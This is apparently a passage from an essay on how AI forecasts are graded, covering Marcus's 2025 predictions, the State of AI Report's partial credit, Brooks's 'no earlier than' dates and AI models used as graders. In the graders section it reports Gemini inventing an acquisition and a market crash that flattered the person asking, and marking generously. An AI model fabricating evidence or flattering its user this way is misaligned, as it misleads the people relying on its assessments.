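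In their dispute about adoption, Habryka and Marcus were looking at different stages. Habryka was impressed by how many companies were trying to put AI into their products, while Marcus wanted to know how many had made it a lasting part of their work. McKinsey's 2025 survey could support either view, since it found wide use of AI but little use of agents at scale.

In his January review, Marcus excluded chipmakers such as Nvidia from his prediction about profits. That is the better reading of his words, because only companies that make models could plausibly split the profits "7 to 10 ways", the same range he had given for the number of models. However, he also wrote in the review that most of these companies had lost money. If so, they had no profits to split, and the prediction was still partly wrong.

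Giving Marcus full marks for his predictions about GPT-5, adoption and profits would raise his score from 3.25 to 6.15. The definitions used to grade those three predictions therefore account for more than three quarters of the gap between the two grades. Habryka thought a score of 4 would be defensible and 5 a stretch.

### Sixteen out of seventeen

Marcus counted sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct, but didn't say which one failed. That score leaves out eight of the 25 predictions he published. Including them would put it between 64%, if all eight failed, and 96%, if all eight were correct.

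It was fair to report the high-confidence group separately, because Marcus had labelled it in advance. A well-calibrated forecaster should get nearly all of these predictions right. But readers also need the medium- and low-confidence results to see whether his labels meant anything. At least one of the medium-confidence predictions looks wrong. Marcus thought 2025 "could well be" the year in which the valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion that October. Even this isn't a clear miss, because "could well be" doesn't commit him to anything.

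Most of the seventeen predictions were also fairly easy. Nine of them mainly predict that something will continue, such as copyright lawsuits, thin regulation in the United States or high power consumption. The no-change method did well in the 2022 tournament, so a list like this should too. In an extreme example, the economist Bryan Caplan got 100% in Luu's grading, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against people who had made bad ones. The programmer Steve Yegge got only 50%, although Luu thought his general picture of the future was quite accurate.

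Marcus also made much the same prediction several times. In three separate items, he predicted that unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors would remain problems for AI, and in a fourth that agents would be far from reliable. If all four came true, merging them into one would leave 13 correct out of 14. The percentage barely changes, but the list contains less evidence than its length suggests. But elsewhere he counted three earlier predictions about o3 as a single item.

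Marcus offered his predictions as an answer to Elon Musk, who had guessed that AI would probably be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025. Predicting more of the same was still useful compared with that forecast, but it would be much less impressive compared with the forecasts of people who already expected slow progress.

### The State of AI Report's partial credit

The annual State of AI Report (2026) ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and its authors grade them in the following year's edition. They have graded 69 so far, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. A partial is a prediction that pointed in the right direction but failed a specific condition. The authors publish a strict hit rate, which ignores partials, and an accuracy figure that counts each partial as half a hit. The last column of the table counts partials as full hits, as a more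 generous forecaster might.

| Year of forecast | Hits | Partials | Misses | Partials count 0 | Partials count ½ | Partials count 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 | 31 | 8 | 20 | 53% | 59% | 66% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

Half of the 2025 grades were partials, compared with 14% of earlier grades. The 2025 forecasts therefore scored far worse than usual if partials count for nothing, but slightly better than usual if they count in full.

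Some of the five partial verdicts look generous. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives the reason for every verdict, and a strict grader would call two of the partials misses. One was the forecast that an attack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. The UN Security Council did discuss the risks of AI, but the authors couldn't establish that there had been an emergency debate or that an attack had prompted it. The other forecast needed President Trump to ban state AI laws by executive order and the Supreme Court to find the order unconstitutional. Trump issued an order that put pressure on the states, and the authors found no Supreme Court ruling that it was unconstitutional.

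A third forecast was that opposition to data centres would sway some elections in November 2026. The authors gave it a partial before the elections took place. In 2024 they also gave a partial to a forecast about an investigation into AI and that year's election, commenting "Not yet, but there's still time". Both forecasts should have stayed open. Leaving out the data-centre forecast and marking the two discussed earlier as misses would give the 2025 set a score of 22% with no credit for partials and 33% with half credit.

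A few older hits are also doubtful. In 2021 the authors predicted that a new kind of image-recognition model would match the record accuracy of 90.88% with a tenth of the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They counted this as a hit based on a Google model that scored 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, which met neither condition. They also counted as a hit the prediction that an AI-generated song would reach the American top ten or Spotify's top hits of 2024, partly because one had reached number 27 in Germany.

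The authors promise never to edit a prediction's wording after publication, but they disclose in a note on one of the hits that the 2024 edition had "broadened" it. The original forecast was that a large AI company would acquire a chip company, and the later version also allowed the company to build one.

These doubts don't change the overall record much. Counting those three hits as misses, along with a 2021 hit that the authors justified only by "progress in this direction", would lower the strict rate from 48% to 42%. The authors are also stricter than Kurzweil about dates. In 2018 they predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become part of the trade war between America and China, and in 2019 they marked the prediction a miss. By 2022 chips were central to American export controls, so Kurzweil would probably have called the forecast essentially correct.

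The forecasters argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison, because most of their forecasts are about unlikely events and anyone could score well by predicting that nothing unusual would happen. Their grades only partly support this. Under strict grading, someone who bet against all 69 forecasts would have been right 36 times, or 52%. That is better than the forecasters' 48%, but it is not a high score. Either the events weren't very unlikely, or the forecasters were good at choosing which unlikely events would happen. We can't tell which, because they gave no probabilities.

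### Brooks's "no earlier than" dates

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In many of them, he predicted only that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction can fail only if progress is faster than he expected.

Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. In mid-2026, Brooks marked the prediction as accurate in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), although he also called the date "probably wildly optimistic". He says the same of his dates for people on Mars, but still expects to mark them "not wrong" in the 2030s. When "not before" predictions are graded this way, a forecaster who expects something in ten years gets full credit even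 if it never happens.

In the same review, Brooks graded seven predictions up to 18 months before their deadlines. One was that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of America's 100 biggest cities before 2028. He reasoned that Waymo might reach ten cities in 2026 but could not then grow fivefold in a year. By November Waymo had 13 operating areas, so it would still need nearly four times as many by the end of 2027. His grade is very likely right, but it is itself a forecast, so "98% likely to be correct" would be more accurate than "correct".

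Early grading is most misleading when forecasters close only the cases that favour them. Brooks avoided this by grading all seven of his remaining predictions dated before 2030, one of which was a miss. He had predicted that tourist flights to the edge of space would happen more than once a week by 2026. He introduces this prediction as correct, but a few paragraphs later admits that he "was too optimistic".

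The most important test of Brooks's grading is his prediction that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he thought that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like this, "8 years earlier than I predicted". He still hasn't marked the prediction wrong. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he explains that he allows himself some "hemming and hawing" when a company seems to have achieved something but hasn't delivered what everyone was promised. He doesn't consider Waymo's cars truly driverless because they can ask remote staff for help, and he says they are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop.

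Brooks has a point, since the car companies had promised taxis that didn't need remote staff. But his 2018 prediction didn't mention remote staff, and he raised the issue only after an apparent counterexample had appeared. He excluded services with remote staff when grading that prediction, which would otherwise have been wrong. He then agreed to count them for the 50-city prediction. As he says, this made it harder for him to be right, but it didn't change the result, because Waymo was nowhere near 50 cities.

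### AI models as graders

AI models could replace the volunteers and grade 172 statements without fatigue. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) distinguishes grading from forecasting, because a grader has to establish what happened, as a fact-checker does, rather than estimate a probability.

AI models grade predictions well when the question is precise. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), AI agents settled 1,499 forecasting questions. Gemini 3 Pro did most of the work, and Claude Opus 4.5 handled the disputed cases. A human expert then checked 100 of the answers and found four errors. Two were wrong answers. The other two came from questions with no proper answer. The expert thought the sample had three of these, and the agents threw out only one. This weakness is worrying for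 grading predictions as vague as "modest lasting corporate adoption".

Precise wording doesn't prevent every dispute. On Polymarket, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on contested outcomes. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) reports that language models with access to public information closely matched the results of these votes. But the models couldn't predict from the rules alone which markets traders would contest, because the disputes depended on how events unfolded.

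Models can also disagree with each other. dschnurr (2025) had GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 grade predictions by the hosts of *All-In*, a podcast about technology and investing. The two models gave the same verdict 89% of the time, and when they differed, Grok was more likely to choose "wrong". Lenz Research, part of a fact-checking company, found less agreement on 1,000 factual claims. Two versions of Gemini 3 Pro, one with web search and one without, agreed on 75% of the claims, but no other pair agreed on more than 65%.

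In late 2025 the newsletter writer dantaylorwatt, in *AI predictions 2025 report card*, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to mark each of his 16 predictions for the year out of ten. The table compares their marks with his own, including the marks for two predictions on which Gemini invented evidence.

| Grader | Average of the 16 marks | Overall grade given | Microsoft or Amazon buys a major AI start-up | The AI investment bubble starts to deflate |
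|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.1 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude | 6.4 | 6.8 | 0 | 7 |
| Gemini | 7.9 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| dantaylorwatt | 6.1 | 6.8 | 0 | 5 |

Gemini invented two events that favoured the person who had asked for the grade. It gave the start-up prediction full marks because, it wrote, Microsoft had bought a company called Synapse AI for $9.5 billion, but neither the company nor the deal existed. It also made up a "Great AI Correction" in August 2025 that had supposedly cut the value of some AI companies by 40%. When dantaylorwatt challenged it, Gemini replied that its search results had stopped in August and that it had invented events to fill the gap.

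Gemini was lenient in general, since its marks for the other 14 predictions averaged 7.6, compared with 6.5 for ChatGPT and 6.8 for Claude. The human grader was lenient in his overall mark, giving himself 6.8, the same as Claude, although his 16 marks average only 6.1. He had also read the models' assessments before settling on his marks, so his agreement with Claude is weak evidence that either was right.

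Asking a model for a specific example can show that a grade lacks evidence. According to Planned Obsolescence, when Cotra had Fable and Sol help review her predictions for 2026, Fable's first answer was that AI had already made a coherent four-minute film with two characters. She asked both models for the best examples, and they returned simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around, so she marked the prediction as close instead of done.

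Models make it practical to grade far more predictions than volunteers could. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) used Claude and ChatGPT to check 2,218 claims from Marcus's newsletter and found him most accurate when he made specific technical criticisms. A collection that large makes it harder to pick only the good or bad predictions, but it may contain the same claim many times.

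### Which remedies work?

Freezing the wording of a prediction is easy and prevents the most obvious abuse. Brooks hasn't changed the text of his predictions since 2018, and puts his later comments in a separate column. But a forecaster can still change what the words mean, as the dispute about "driverless" shows. It would help to write down in advance how a borderline case will be graded, such as whether a taxi that can call a remote assistant counts as driverless.

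A dated prediction should count as wrong if the event comes either too early or too late. For a few predictions, Brooks gave both an earliest and a latest year. For example, he expects capable robot hands to be generally available between 2030 and 2040, so he will be wrong if they arrive in 2028 or haven't arrived by 2041.

Stated probabilities would reveal more about a forecaster's skill than a hit rate does. The State of AI Report got 33 of its 69 forecasts right. If it had given each one a 30% chance, you would expect about 21 hits, so 33 would show that the forecasts were too cautious. If it had given each one a 70% chance, you would expect about 48, and 33 would show serious overconfidence. Probabilities also remove most of the reward for easy predictions, because readers can see that the forecaster thought them nearly certain. They don't help with vague wording, as Cotra found with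 her forecast of a publishable mathematics paper.

Outside graders don't have their own reputations at stake, but they can have opinions about the forecaster. Kurzweil's assessors all knew whose predictions they were judging, and so did Habryka. METR hid who wrote the code from the maintainers who reviewed it, and graders could often judge predictions without knowing who made them, at least when the forecaster isn't famous for them. Having several graders also shows which predictions are too vague to grade. If half of them answer "true" and half "false", that disagreement is more informative than the average of their answers.

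Comparing a forecaster with a simple baseline shows whether a high score required any skill. The baseline can be a forecast that nothing changes, but what other people were forecasting at the time is often better. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives and others had made by 2017. By his count, 18 were due by the end of 2025, and none of them had come true. His own "no earlier than" dates look much better compared with these predictions than they do alone. A reader of Armstrong's results suggested asking non-experts, before the outcomes are known, which of a forecaster's predictions they agree with. That would also avoid judging in hindsight which predictions were obvious.

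Habryka turned each of Marcus's predictions into its opposite and asked which version fitted the year better. This method works well for vague claims, because a prediction that fits no better than its opposite deserves little credit. But the result depends on the choice of opposite. For "modest lasting corporate adoption", Habryka chose adoption that was either close to zero or among the fastest of any technology in American history. Adoption that was faster than modest but not among the fastest would fit neither version. The plain opposite, "adoption will not be modest or will not last", covers every case but requires someone to define "modest".

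Another commenter on the dispute tried to fix the GPT-5 prediction by making it precise. Under the new version, no company would publicly release a system in 2024 whose larger-scale training on text made it as big an advance over GPT-4 as GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. The commenter thought this version was clearly correct, but that few people they knew would have disagreed with it at the time.

A bet gives someone else a reason to insist on clear terms before the outcome is known. Kurzweil and Kapor negotiated elaborate rules for their Turing test, and Marcus bet the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. When nobody has bet against a prediction, its grader can at least commit to conditions for changing the verdict. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of the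 essay's predictions as on track and one as clearly wrong, and leaves four undecided. It also specifies what new evidence would reverse each verdict.
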